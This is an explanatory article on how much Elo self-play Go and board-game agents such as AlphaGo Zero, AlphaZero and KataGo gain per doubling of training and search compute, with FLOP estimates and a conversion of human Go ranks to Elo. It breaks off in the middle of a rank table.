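# Elo gained per doubling of training compute in self-play Go and board game agents

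## What Elo and a doubling of compute mean for a self-play agent

A self-play agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, starting from random play and knowing only the rules. The best-known examples play Go, in which two players place black and white stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. Researchers measure an agent's strength with an Elo rating, which is also used for chess players. Training compute is all the computation used to produce the agent. Plotting Elo against training compute gives a learning curve, and the Elo gained per doubling of compute measures how steep that curve is.

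AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the London laboratory DeepMind, can be used to count how many times training compute doubles as an agent goes from random play to surpassing the best humans. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the program started from completely random moves. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the earlier program that had beaten Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0.

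The number of doublings in a training run depends on where the count starts. It can't start at zero compute, because doubling zero still gives zero. If the machines ran at a steady rate, the first 36 hours contain about 11 doublings counted from the end of the first minute, but only about 5 counted from the end of the first hour. Silver and colleagues describe the play in a game from hour 3 as greedy for captures, much like a human beginner's. Going from hour 3 to hour 36 multiplies the training time by 12, which is about 3.6 doublings. That figure is only a rough estimate of the doublings from beginner strength, because a description of one game is weak evidence of strength and hours are an imprecise measure of compute. A better estimate would still need two points on a scale of strength and the compute used to reach each.

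### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind applied to chess and shogi as well as Go, learn by repeating one cycle.

The cycle starts with a neural network that takes a board position and returns a probability for every move (the vector $p$) and a number $v$ between −1 and +1, which estimates who will win. Its weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

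The network does not pick moves by itself during training. A tree search does that, with the network as its guide. In each simulation the search walks down from the current position through the moves it has explored so far, at every step taking the move with the highest $Q + U$. Here $Q$ is the average value found below that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that look promising but have had few visits:

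$$U(s,a) = c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ counts the visits so far, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets how much the search explores. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the search calls the network once, adds the position, and carries the value $v$ back up the path to update the averages. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations before each move. The search then turns the visit counts at the root into a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$. These draw on hundreds of network evaluations rather than one, and usually favour much stronger moves than the network's own probabilities, $p$.

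The program plays both sides of a game this way. For the first 30 moves it picks in proportion to the visit counts, and after that it takes the most-visited move. Some random noise at the top of the tree gives every move a chance of a trial. The finished game has a result $z$, +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, and the program stores each position together with its $\pi$ and its $z$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

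$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the next batch of games supplies better targets. The network is therefore always imitating a somewhat stronger player, which is itself plus search. This isn't circular because the rules of the game determine the result $z$, regardless of what the network predicted.

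In AlphaGo Zero, a new checkpoint (a network saved partway through training) could generate self-play games only after winning more than 55% of 400 games against the current best network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which drops this test, always plays with its latest weights, and halves the search to 800 simulations per move. Researchers can play either program's checkpoints against one another and rate them, so the checkpoints also serve as points on the learning curve. Self-play games account for nearly all the training compute in both programs, since each move takes hundreds of network evaluations.

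### What a rating difference predicts

Elo ratings predict scores. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and a player rated $d$ points above the opponent has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Under the Elo formula, equal ratings give each player an expected score of ½, a 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 10/11, or odds of 10 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every player in a pool changes no prediction, and a rating means little until the zero point is specified. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied the connection game Hex, set zero at perfect play, so ordinary players have negative ratings. The AlphaGo Zero team instead tied its scale to the published ratings of older Go programs and to matches against human professionals. Elo points also aren't comparable between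 games. For instance, strong chess players draw often, which compresses chess ratings relative to Go ratings.

The final AlphaGo Zero, a larger network that trained for 40 days, was rated 5,185, against 4,858 for AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had also learned from human games. The formula predicts a score of 87% from this 327-point gap, and AlphaGo Zero won 89 of their 100 games. The ratings come from games at 5 seconds a move, while the match gave each side two hours, so some of that agreement is luck. The formula printed in the two DeepMind papers has $e$ where the 10 belongs. With the stated constant of 1/400, that version would turn a 200-point lead into a 62% score, but a caption in the AlphaGo Zero paper gives 75%, which is consistent with base 10.

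The same model has an older form, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength $\gamma$:

$$E_i = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, relay a helpful picture of Elo as a lottery. Each player holds $\gamma$ tickets and one random draw decides the game, so player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i + \gamma_j)$. Elo is this strength on a logarithmic scale, $r = 400\log_{10}\gamma$, so a player who gains 400 Elo has ten times as many tickets as before. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\gamma_i$ gives $1/(1 + \gamma_j/\gamma_i)$. Since $\gamma_j/\gamma_i = 10^{-d/400}$, where $d = r_i - r_j$, this is the same as the standard Elo formula, $1/(1 + 10^{-d/400})$.

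An agent's odds of winning can keep doubling, but its win rate can't exceed 100%. If an agent starts level with a fixed opponent and its odds double repeatedly, its expected score goes 67%, 80%, 89%, 94%, 97%. Each doubling is the same gain in Elo, though a chart of those percentages makes progress appear to slow. Elo ratings avoid this problem by linking opponents of similar strength, with A rated against B, B against C, and so on. This works only if A's results against B reliably predict how A would do against C. Progress can also reach a real limit in a game simple enough for perfect play, where the Elo curve flattens once the agent plays perfectly.

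### From a straight line to a power of compute

Published learning curves usually put Elo on the vertical axis and compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Suppose the curve is a straight line there, so that each tenfold increase in compute $C$ adds the same $b$ points:

$$r = a + b\log_{10} C$$

Strength is $\gamma = 10^{r/400}$. Substituting the line gives

$$\gamma = 10^{a/400}\,C^{\,b/400} \propto C^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{b}{400}$$

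A straight line in Elo is therefore a power law in strength, and $\alpha$ is its scaling exponent. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, spell out this step and suggest that power laws in game-playing agents sometimes went unnoticed because Elo had already taken the logarithm. The expected score between two agents becomes

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1 + (C_j/C_i)^{\alpha}}$$

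and only the ratio of their compute is left in it. On the straight part of the curve, an agent with twice its opponent's compute has the same edge whether both of them are weak or both are strong.

A tenfold increase in compute is 3.32 doublings, so a gain of $b$ Elo per tenfold increase equals $b/3.32$ Elo per doubling. The scaling exponent is the Elo per doubling divided by about 120.

| Elo per doubling | Elo per tenfold | Scaling exponent | Expected score with 2× the compute | Expected score with 10× the compute |
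|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 199 | 0.50 | 58.5% | 76% |
| 120 | 399 | 1.00 | 66.6% | 91% |
| 150 | 498 | 1.25 | 70.3% | 95% |
| 250 | 830 | 2.08 | 80.8% | 99% |

At 120 Elo per doubling, strength is proportional to compute. Jones has a toy model for this case, in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, the highest of the 300 is equally likely to be any of them, so the first player wins two times in three. Jones gives "two thirds" as the memorable version of his Hex result, though his measured slope of about 500 Elo per tenfold increase in compute belongs in the 150 row, nearer 70%. The gap in win rate is small, but it adds up over many doublings. In the toy model, more draws alone will not produce an exponent above 1, so the draws themselves would have to get better as compute grows.

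### Slope, intercept and width

Three different quantities can be read off a learning curve, and they are easy to run together.

The slope is the Elo gained per doubling. The intercept is the amount of compute it takes to reach some given strength, such as AlphaGo Lee's. The width is the number of doublings between two strengths, for example between a strong amateur with a dan grade (the upper band of Go's amateur ranks) and a top professional. If the two strengths need compute $C_A$ and $C_B$, then

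$$\text{width} = \log_2\frac{C_B}{C_A}$$

and on a straight line this equals the rating gap divided by the slope.

If a new training method needs a quarter of the compute at every level of play, the whole curve moves two doublings to the left. The intercept falls, which makes training much cheaper, but the slope and width stay the same. Jones's Hex curves show that the intercept can change without the slope in practice, since one slope fits every board size while the compute needed for perfect play rises sevenfold with each step up in size. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that a known slope lets a researcher budget compute for a target strength before training starts.

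Compute estimates are most sensitive to the Elo gained per doubling. If two players are 1,500 Elo apart, a gain of 250 Elo per doubling puts 6 doublings between them, a factor of 64 in compute. At 60 Elo per doubling, the difference is 25 doublings, a factor of about 34 million. An error in the rating gap has a similar effect, and the gap between human ranks is uncertain.

Dividing the Elo gap by the slope also gives the wrong number of doublings when the curve bends. For example, an agent that gains 250 Elo per doubling over the first 750 points and 75 per doubling over the next 750 needs 3 + 10 = 13 doublings to cover the gap. Dividing the gap by the average of the two slopes gives about 9. The safe method is to read off the compute at each end of the gap and take the ratio.

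People who study the speed of AI progress care about how much compute separates two levels of ability because, at a given rate of compute growth, it determines how long AI systems take to get from one to the other. A report from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, estimates that AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks is roughly four orders of magnitude of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), or 13 doublings, away from artificial general intelligence, and treats anything from one to eight orders of magnitude as plausible. The corresponding distance can be measured in board games. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* argues that slow progress through the human range in narrow fields would suggest the same for general AI, but allows that board games may be a special case.

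## Counting training compute and fixing the search used in play

Elo gained per doubling depends on the unit used to measure training. Published curves plot ratings against FLOP, chip time, network evaluations, games, training steps or hours. AlphaGo Zero's two complete training runs are about 2 to nearly 4 doublings apart, depending on the unit. Ratings also depend on how much search an agent runs before each move in the rating games, which is separate from training compute.

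### Units of training compute

The most portable unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A FLOP total doesn't depend on the machine that ran the calculation, so it can be used to compare runs made years apart on different chips. The AlphaGo Zero paper doesn't give a FLOP total, so readers have to work it out.

Chip time is easier to record. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program, and put its main run at about 1.4 GPU-years (a GPU is a graphics processor). Wu gives 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, and 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero's main Go run (a TPU is Google's own chip for neural networks). KataGo and ELF used the same model of GPU, so their chip times can be usefully compared, and ELF's was about 50 times KataGo's. ELF and AlphaZero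 used different chips, so the ratio of their chip times means very little. Chip time also includes any time the chips sat idle.

To get around differences in hardware, Wu counted equivalent network evaluations. The cost of one evaluation is roughly proportional to $b\,c^2$ for a network with $b$ residual blocks and $c$ channels. Each block contains two convolution layers, and each layer connects all $c$ input channels to all $c$ output channels, which is where the square comes from. With the usual 3×3 filters on a 19×19 board of 361 points, and two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per weight, this converts to FLOP:

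$$F \approx 361 \times 9 \times 2 \times 2 \times b\,c^2 \approx 13{,}000\,b\,c^2$$

KataGo's run began with a 6×96 network and ended with a 20×256 one, which by this formula costs 24 times as much to evaluate.

The number of games can stand in for training compute only if network size, visits per move and game length all stay the same. At least two of these changed during KataGo's run, because Wu enlarged the network and raised the search caps. The program ran a full search on a randomly chosen quarter of turns and a fast search on the rest. The caps rose from 600 and 100 visits to 1,000 and 200, which raised the average per turn from 225 to 400. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a chess program that likewise raises its search cap in stages, from 300 visits to 800. When later games use more compute than earlier ones, doubling the number of games more than doubles the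 compute, so a plot against games makes the learning curve look too steep.

Training steps measure compute under the same conditions, provided each step also uses the same number of new games. Training hours measure it if the hardware is constant and runs at a steady rate. Hours can then be a better measure than games, because they include the extra time a larger network or a deeper search takes.

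AlphaGo Zero's two runs show how much the choice matters. The FLOP row is an estimate, explained below.

| Measure | 20-block run | 40-block run | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 0.7 million | 3.1 million | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Estimated FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 12 | 3.6 |
| Days | 3 | 40 | 13 | 3.7 |

If the larger run had ended 500 Elo above the smaller one, the gain would be 233 Elo per doubling of training steps but 139 Elo per doubling of FLOP.

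### Why self-play is nearly the whole bill

Neumann and Gros calculate training compute for their Connect Four and Pentago agents as a product of four numbers:

$$C = S \cdot T \cdot F \cdot D$$

$S$ is the number of training steps, $D$ is the number of new positions the program must generate before each step, $T$ is the number of simulations per move, and $F$ is the FLOP needed for one forward pass, meaning one evaluation of a position by the network. $S \cdot D$ is the number of positions played. Multiplying by $T$ gives the number of network evaluations, and multiplying that by $F$ gives the total FLOP. They set $T$ to the maximum allowed, which slightly overcounts simulations for late positions where the search has already explored every remaining line of play.

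The formula leaves out the compute used to adjust the weights, which is negligible at Neumann and Gros's settings. Their program keeps 65,536 recent positions in a buffer, and each one stays for 10 training steps, so every step needs about 6,550 new positions. At 300 simulations each, that is nearly 2 million forward passes. The step then runs a backward pass, the calculation that determines how to change the weights, on a batch of 1,024 positions. This gives about 1,900 forward passes per backward pass, in line with the rough figure of 2,000 that they report. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the formula misses a fraction of one percent of the total.

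### An estimate for AlphaGo Zero

The same method works for AlphaGo Zero, with the positions played written as games times moves per game:

$$C \approx \text{games} \times \text{moves per game} \times \text{simulations per move} \times F$$

Silver and colleagues report the number of games in each run, the 1,600 simulations per move, and the network's layers, which determine $F$. The smaller network has an initial convolution followed by 19 residual blocks of 256 channels. Those blocks contain 38 layers, each needing about 213 million multiply-adds, and the rest of the network adds well under 1%. One evaluation therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. The larger network has 39 blocks and takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per evaluation.

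The missing number is the average length of a game. Wu's totals imply about 230 moves for KataGo, which recorded 241 million positions from 4.2 million games while keeping only about one turn in four. Some of those games used smaller boards, which pulls the average down. AlphaGo Zero resigned most of its clearly lost games, which shortens them. *Speculative Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), a paper on speeding up this kind of training, assumes 150 positions per game for AlphaZero. Taking 200 moves as a compromise,

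$$4.9\times10^{6} \times 200 \times 1{,}600 \times 1.6\times10^{10} \approx 2.5\times10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

$$29\times10^{6} \times 200 \times 1{,}600 \times 3.3\times10^{10} \approx 3.1\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

If games average between 150 and 230 moves, AlphaGo Zero's shorter run took 1.9 to 2.9 × 10²² FLOP and its longer run took 2.3 to 3.5 × 10²³. *Speculative Monte Carlo Tree Search* gives a figure of 21 million training games for AlphaZero. With 800 simulations per move, the 20×256 network and the same 200 moves per game, AlphaZero's training took about 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, roughly twice as much as AlphaGo Zero's shorter run.

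Several smaller items pull the AlphaGo Zero estimates up or down:

- Adjusting the weights adds about 0.3%. The shorter run trained on 1.4 billion positions, against 1.6 trillion network evaluations in self-play.
- The 400 test games for each new checkpoint add about 6% to the shorter run and 4% to the longer one.
- Simulations that reach a finished game need no network call, and the longer run also stored positions it had already met. Wu took 20% off ELF's count for savings of the second kind.
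- DeepMind tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run, and the estimate leaves that run out.

None of these looks large enough to change the order of magnitude, although the compute used in the preliminary run is unknown. Dividing each of the two totals by the length of its run gives about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, as one would expect if DeepMind used similar hardware for both. Hours are therefore a reasonable substitute for compute when comparing the two runs, though this doesn't prove that the rate was steady within either of them.

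Neumann and Gros took published compute totals for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero from surveys by Sevilla and colleagues (2022) and Amodei and colleagues (2018), and concluded that both networks may have been up to 100 times too small for the compute spent on them. A factor-of-two error in those totals would hardly affect that conclusion, because in their fit the best network size grows with training compute $C$ as $C^{0.62}$. Doubling $C$ therefore multiplies the best size by only about 1.5.

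A constant error in the count affects a learning curve even less. If games actually average 230 moves rather than 200, the whole curve shifts by 0.2 doublings but keeps its slope and width. The error matters when it changes during training, for instance if games between near-random players run much longer than later ones.

### The second budget

The network is fixed once training ends, but its strength in a match still depends on how much it searches. The final AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with 5 seconds of search per move. Silver and colleagues also rated it without search, where it played whichever move the network gave the highest probability, and its rating was 3,055. The 2,130-point difference comes entirely from compute used during the game.

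Dividing this gap of 2,130 Elo by the number of doublings in search gives a rough slope. In self-play, 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, so 5 seconds allows about 20,000, or perhaps 10,000 if the larger network runs at half the speed. Playing without search takes one evaluation. The difference is 13 or 14 doublings, for an average of 150 to 160 Elo each, though the gain may vary a good deal from one doubling to the next. The estimate of the gap is also indirect, since the weaker player should win only about one game in 200,000, and no tournament could measure that head to head.

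The time limit also differs between parts of the AlphaGo Zero paper. The learning curves use 0.4 seconds per move and the final tournament uses 5 seconds, a difference of 3.6 doublings in search time. Adding a tournament rating to the end of a learning curve therefore credits training with Elo that came from the longer search.

### Exchanging training for search

An agent can reach a given strength with a well-trained network that searches little or a less-trained network that searches more. Jones measured this trade-off on a 9×9 Hex board and found that 10 times as much training compute reduces the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, down to the minimum of one evaluation per move. One doubling of training compute is therefore worth about 1.2 doublings of search.

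Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, repeated and extended the Hex experiments. They fitted the rating as a sum of two S-shaped curves, one in training compute $C$ and one in the number of search nodes $M$ (roughly, visits):

$$R = E + \sigma_1(\log C) + \sigma_2(\log M)$$

Here $E$ is a constant. We get the exchange rate by holding $R$ constant. If a doubling of training adds $s_C$ points and a doubling of search adds $s_M$, a doubling of training replaces $s_C/s_M$ doublings of search. An S-curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the rate must change as an agent improves.

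In Hex, the exchange rate between training and search depends on how strong the agent is. Villalobos and Atkinson consider the exchange efficient where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. Within that range, a tenfold increase in training can replace a bit more than a 40-fold increase in search for weak agents, but for strong agents a 40-fold increase in training replaces only about a 13-fold increase in search. At perfect play, more training can no longer make up for a shallow search. Jones's 15-for-10 rate is therefore best read as an average over part of the range. It is unclear how far these results apply to Go, since Go agents on a full board are nowhere near a known ceiling of perfect play.

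### What a doubling of visits is worth in Go

The most direct measurement in Go comes from a personal blog post, *Modeling Elo Ratings for KataGo 18b and 28b Networks* (2024). Its author had two KataGo networks, one of 18 blocks and one of 28, play each other at many combinations of visits. A logistic regression then fitted the 28-block network's chance of winning when the 18-block network has $x$ visits and the 28-block network has $y$. As a rating difference, the fit is

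$$\text{Elo} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,(0.344 - 1.500\ln x + 1.553\ln y)$$

Doubling $x$ changes the bracket by $1.500 \times \ln 2$, which adds 181 Elo for the 18-block network. A doubling adds 187 Elo for the 28-block network. Both gains are somewhat above the AlphaGo Zero average.

These estimates deserve some caution because the author ran the games on a laptop and gives no error bars. The method also favoured games between about evenly matched networks, which are better for locating the break-even point than for measuring the slope. The formula assumes a constant gain per doubling, so it can't show whether the gain shrinks at high visit counts.

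Older programs gained less. Pachi, a Go program from before AlphaGo, rose from about −20 Elo with 125,000 playouts on one machine to about 150 with a million playouts across four, according to test results cited in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 57 Elo per doubling of playouts, which is probably an underestimate because splitting a search across machines weakens it.

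Results from other games vary widely. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* reports a trend of about 81 Elo per doubling with a frozen chess network, over the middle and upper part of its range. Its scores against a fixed opponent imply a gain of about 158 Elo from 200 to 400 visits and about 163 over the next two doublings combined, though the individual steps are noisy. In crazyhouse, a chess variant where players can return captured pieces to the board, *Learning to Play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports a gain of 241 ± 89 Elo from doubling the search to 1,600 simulations. *AlphaViT* (2024) reports large gains for a tree-search player in Connect Four up to 1,600 simulations, but increasing the search to 6,400 added only about 30 Elo.

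KataGo's author, lightvector, wrote in *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* that Elo generally grows, to a first approximation, with the logarithm of learning, of computation per move and of model size. However, the slope can differ between networks. On the same Go forum, inbae (2020) discussed a scaling test in those terms in *KataGo V1.3*, replying to another member's example of a network that needs 1.5 times its rival's visits to keep up at around 1,000 visits and 2.5 times at around 10,000. If that happens, a rating gap measured at one search setting will be wrong at another.

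### Equal visits or equal time

Matches often give both sides the same number of visits, which is easy to reproduce on any computer. A larger network uses more compute per visit, so equal visits give it more total compute. Wu pointed out this bias in KataGo's comparison with Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers trained over several years. The ratings used 1,600 visits for every program, but Leela Zero's final network had 40 blocks, twice as many as ELF's. Doubling visits adds roughly 180 Elo, so a twofold compute advantage would add about the same amount.

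The size of the bias depends on what "the same compute" means. The table illustrates this with the two networks from the KataGo blog post, which also gives their speeds. It shows how the 28-block network would do under four rules, as predicted by the fitted formula, when the 18-block network uses 512 visits. The FLOP row uses $b\,c^2$, with 384 channels for the smaller network and 512 for the larger.

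| What both sides get equally | Visits for the 28-block network | Its Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 512 | +117 |
| Time, one search thread | 332 | 0 |
| Time, tuned number of threads | 223 | −107 |
| Estimated FLOP | 185 | −157 |

Either network in the same pair can come out ahead, one by 117 Elo or the other by 157. On one thread, the larger network runs at 65% of the smaller one's speed even though each of its evaluations needs 2.8 times the FLOP, presumably because a single thread leaves much of the chip idle. Tuning the number of threads brings the speed ratio closer to the FLOP ratio. The third row leaves out the strength lost when many threads share a search, but KataGo's formula for that loss gives similar values for the two networks, 133 and 123 Elo.

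The 28-block network in these games was a preliminary version. The KataGo project released its first official one in May 2024 and wrote that the new series should beat the 18-block networks at equal time under normal usage, and that it was by far the strongest per visit. More training had apparently reversed the result, so the negative numbers in the table apply to the two network files tested, not to larger networks in general.

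Neumann and Gros ran a more systematic test in Connect Four. Their main experiments give every agent 300 simulations per move regardless of its size. In an appendix, they instead fix the compute per move, so that a network needing ten times as much compute per simulation gets a tenth of the simulations, and play fully trained agents against each other. Larger networks still win up to a certain size, which is greater when agents have more compute per move. Even with a lot of compute per move, strength grows more slowly with network size than it does at equal simulations, which makes sense when the smallest agents search up to 100 times more than the largest.

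When two networks are the same size, it hardly matters whether matches are played at equal playouts or equal time. KataGo's final network was as large as ELF's, and in Wu's three 400-game matches between them, KataGo led by 69 Elo at equal playouts and by 81 and 96 Elo at equal time. Each figure has a margin of error of about 36 Elo, so the three results are consistent.

Which quantity to hold fixed depends on the question. Fixed visits are suitable for measuring how much a network of one size gains from further training, because every checkpoint uses the same compute per visit. AlphaGo Zero's learning curves make this kind of comparison with fixed time, which is equivalent when network size doesn't change. Testing whether a larger network is worth using requires equal time on the intended hardware, or equal FLOP for an answer that doesn't depend on hardware. A developer who wants to reach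 a given strength with the least total compute has to vary both the training and search budgets, and the best split depends on how many games the finished agent will play.

When a training run moves to larger networks, rating them all at the same number of visits gives the later networks more compute per move. KataGo's final network uses 24 times as many FLOPs per visit as its first, or 4.6 doublings. If each doubling of visits is worth 150 Elo, rating the networks at equal FLOPs instead would reduce the measured gain by almost 700 points. The reduction would be smaller at equal time on real hardware, because small networks rarely run as fast as their FLOP counts suggest.

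The amount of search also affects how much training an agent needs to reach a given human rank. An agent that searches 20,000 positions per move will reach professional strength earlier in training than the same agent searching 800. If the Elo contributions of training and search add, as in Villalobos and Atkinson's formula, extra search raises the whole learning curve by the same amount. This leaves the number of training doublings between amateur and professional strength unchanged if the curve is a straight line. If the curve bends, the agent passes through the human range at an earlier stage of training, where the slope is different, so a count of doublings across that range holds only for the search setting used to measure it.

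## Placing human Go ranks on the Elo scale

Go ranks measure differences in strength in handicap stones, so they must be converted to Elo to find where an agent's Elo learning curve passes amateur dan strength. The conversion is rough, and it becomes less accurate towards the weakest and strongest ranks.

Go players start at about 30 kyu and move down to 1 kyu as they improve. The next rank up is 1 dan, and amateur dan ranks go up to 7 dan. Professionals have their own scale, from 1 to 9 dan. When two amateurs of different rank play, the weaker one can start with extra stones, about one for each rank of difference, which should make the game even. One amateur rank is therefore worth one stone, or about 14 points of the final score.

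Professional grades are much closer together than amateur ones. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on the website computer-go.info, counts each professional grade as a third of a stone and equates a new professional with an amateur of 6⅓ dan. The European Go Federation's *EGF Official ratings system* equates a new professional with an amateur 7 dan, and its nine professional grades span 2.4 stones. Both sources treat a handicap of $n$ stones as a difference of $n - ½$ stones, because the first "stone" only removes komi, the points White gets for moving second.

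The lowest ranks are less well defined. In the forum thread *Revised European go ratings*, Pio2001 describes entering newcomers to a French tournament as 20 kyu, which he takes to mean anyone who can play an opening on a full board. Another member of the thread uses ranks down to 40 kyu in a children's club and knows a Berlin teacher who goes down to 50. Europe's official list stopped at 20 kyu until the European Go Federation announced a new floor of 30 kyu in *The official database of Go tournaments in Europe*. National associations and Go servers also grade differently, so "3 dan" means little without the name of the system. This also applies to the ranks people give KataGo's networks. The ranks below are European unless stated otherwise.

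### How wide a rank is

The Elo gap between adjacent ranks varies with playing strength. In the forum discussion *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines* (2020), a member named gennan used European tournament records to estimate the gap at about 50 Elo near 10 kyu, 100 near 1 dan and 200 near 7 dan. By these estimates, a player should win about 43% of games without a handicap against an opponent one rank stronger at 10 kyu, but only 24% at 7 dan.

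Stronger players are more consistent, so a one-stone advantage is more likely to last when they play each other. Two 10-kyu players may each lose far more than 14 points in a single fight, which often erases the advantage. Between two 7-dans, it usually lasts to the end of the game.

The European Go Federation's published formula gives a way to check these numbers. Its ratings aren't Elo ratings. They rise by exactly 100 points per rank, with 1 dan at 2,100, and the weaker player's expected score is

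$$E = \frac{1}{1 + e^{D/a}}$$

where $D$ is the difference in European points and $a$ shrinks as players get stronger. (The formula also has a small correction against rating deflation, which makes no difference here.) Setting this equal to the standard Elo formula gives the true Elo difference:

$$d = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{D}{a} \approx 173.7\,\frac{D}{a}$$

One rank corresponds to $D = 100$. The published values of $a$ follow $(4100 - r)/20$, where $r$ is the player's European rating. At 10 kyu, one rank is therefore 116 Elo wide, more than twice gennan's figure.

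The discrepancy comes from the formula rather than from gennan. According to the forum thread *New EGF algorithm implemented*, the original curve was more or less a guess, because little data existed in 1996. Gennan, the Dutch player Dave de Vos, obtained the European game history and rebuilt the ratings from it, a project he introduced under his own name in *Revised European go ratings*. He then came across a paper from about 2001 in which Aleš Cieply, who designed the European system, had compared his own formula with results from 1996 to 2001 and found the same mismatch. Cieply's fit to those results was $a = (3300 - r)/7$. The Federation has since adopted a new curve based on observed results.

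| Rank | European rating | Elo per rank, original formula | Elo per rank, Cieply's fit | gennan's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kyu | 100 | 87 | 38 | – |
| 10 kyu | 1,100 | 116 | 55 | 50 |
| 1 dan | 2,100 | 174 | 101 | 100 |
| 4 dan | 2,400 | 204 | 135 | – |
| 7 dan | 2,700 | 248 | 203 | 200 |

The last two columns agree closely, but they aren't fully independent because both use European tournament games. Labelle (2016), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, compared the original formula with European results from 2006 to 2015 and also judged it a poor fit. He is more critical of the American Go Association's assumption that a stone is worth about 270 Elo at every rank, which is clearly too much for weak players. DeepMind's rule of thumb, that a player one stone stronger wins about 75% of games, converts to 191 Elo per stone and fits only near the top of the amateur ranks.

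The observed results may make ranks look narrower than they are. Cieply blamed the pairing system that most European tournaments use, which matches players on their score as well as their rank. Misrated players are another possible cause. A participant in the thread on the new algorithm gave a hypothetical example in which the lower-rated player wins 20% of games at some rating difference, but a fifth of the pairs are really equal in strength. The upset rate for the other pairs is then 12.5%, which turns an apparent gap of 241 Elo into one of 338. The same participant later simulated the ordinary noise in ratings, about 44 European points at the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan, and found its effect negligible. Systematic misrating remains a possible cause, but nobody in the thread measured it. The statistics are also odd below about 12 kyu, and Labelle suspects this is because the old 20-kyu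 floor gave players of very different strengths the same rank.

At the other end, Cieply's fit makes a rank infinitely wide at a rating of 3,300, or 13 dan. This is also about where Labelle places perfect play, three ranks above the best professionals. The width can't really be infinite, because a nearly perfect player would sometimes play a perfect game and draw. moha used that argument to persuade gennan that a point of komi is worth at most 400 Elo, which would make the last rank below perfection no more than 5,600 Elo wide. KataGo's author, lightvector, thought this cap was too low. The same reasoning would limit chess to a range of 800 Elo, because its only results are a win, a draw and a loss. Chess players' ratings span much more than that.

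### From beginner to world number one

The width changes all the way up the ladder, so a gap of several ranks has to be added up in small steps. With Cieply's fit, the sum from rating $r_1$ to rating $r_2$ is

$$d = 1216\,\ln\frac{3300 - r_1}{3300 - r_2}$$

For example, this gives a difference of $1216 \times \ln(2200/1200)$, or 737 Elo, between 10 kyu and 1 dan. The original formula gives about 1,410 Elo for the same ten ranks.

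For professionals, it is better to use their own results. The website Go Ratings publishes Elo ratings for them and recalculates old ones as new games come in. Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world number one, was rated 3,871 there in July 2025. An ordinary professional with 21 wins and 24 losses was rated 3,237 in February 2026, having faced opponents rated from 2,965 to 3,516 since the previous November. Shin should score about 97.5% against such a player. Weaker professionals on the site include one rated 2,953 in June 2026 and another rated 2,774 in September 2025.

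Some published points systems can't substitute for Elo. In the Korean rankings for October 2026, Shin Jin-seo leads Park Junghwan by 468 points (*Go Star Shin Jin-seo Holds Korea's No. 1 Ranking*, International Business Times, 2026), but their Go Ratings figures from 2025 are only about 210 apart.

The hardest part is joining the amateur scale to the professional one. The table below uses the European convention that amateur 7 dan equals a new professional, and places both at 2,774, the lowest professional rating above. De Vos instead mapped DeepMind's ratings onto his revised scale and put AlphaGo Fan at 7 professional dan. Working down from that point with Cieply's fit gives about 2,710 for amateur 7 dan, which is close to the table's figure. But if a new professional is about as strong as the player rated 2,953, every rank from amateur 7 dan down moves up by about 180 points.

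| Step | Elo gap | Plausible range | Rating at the upper end | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 kyu to 20 kyu | 330 | 200–800 | 740 | Cieply's fit, extended below its data |
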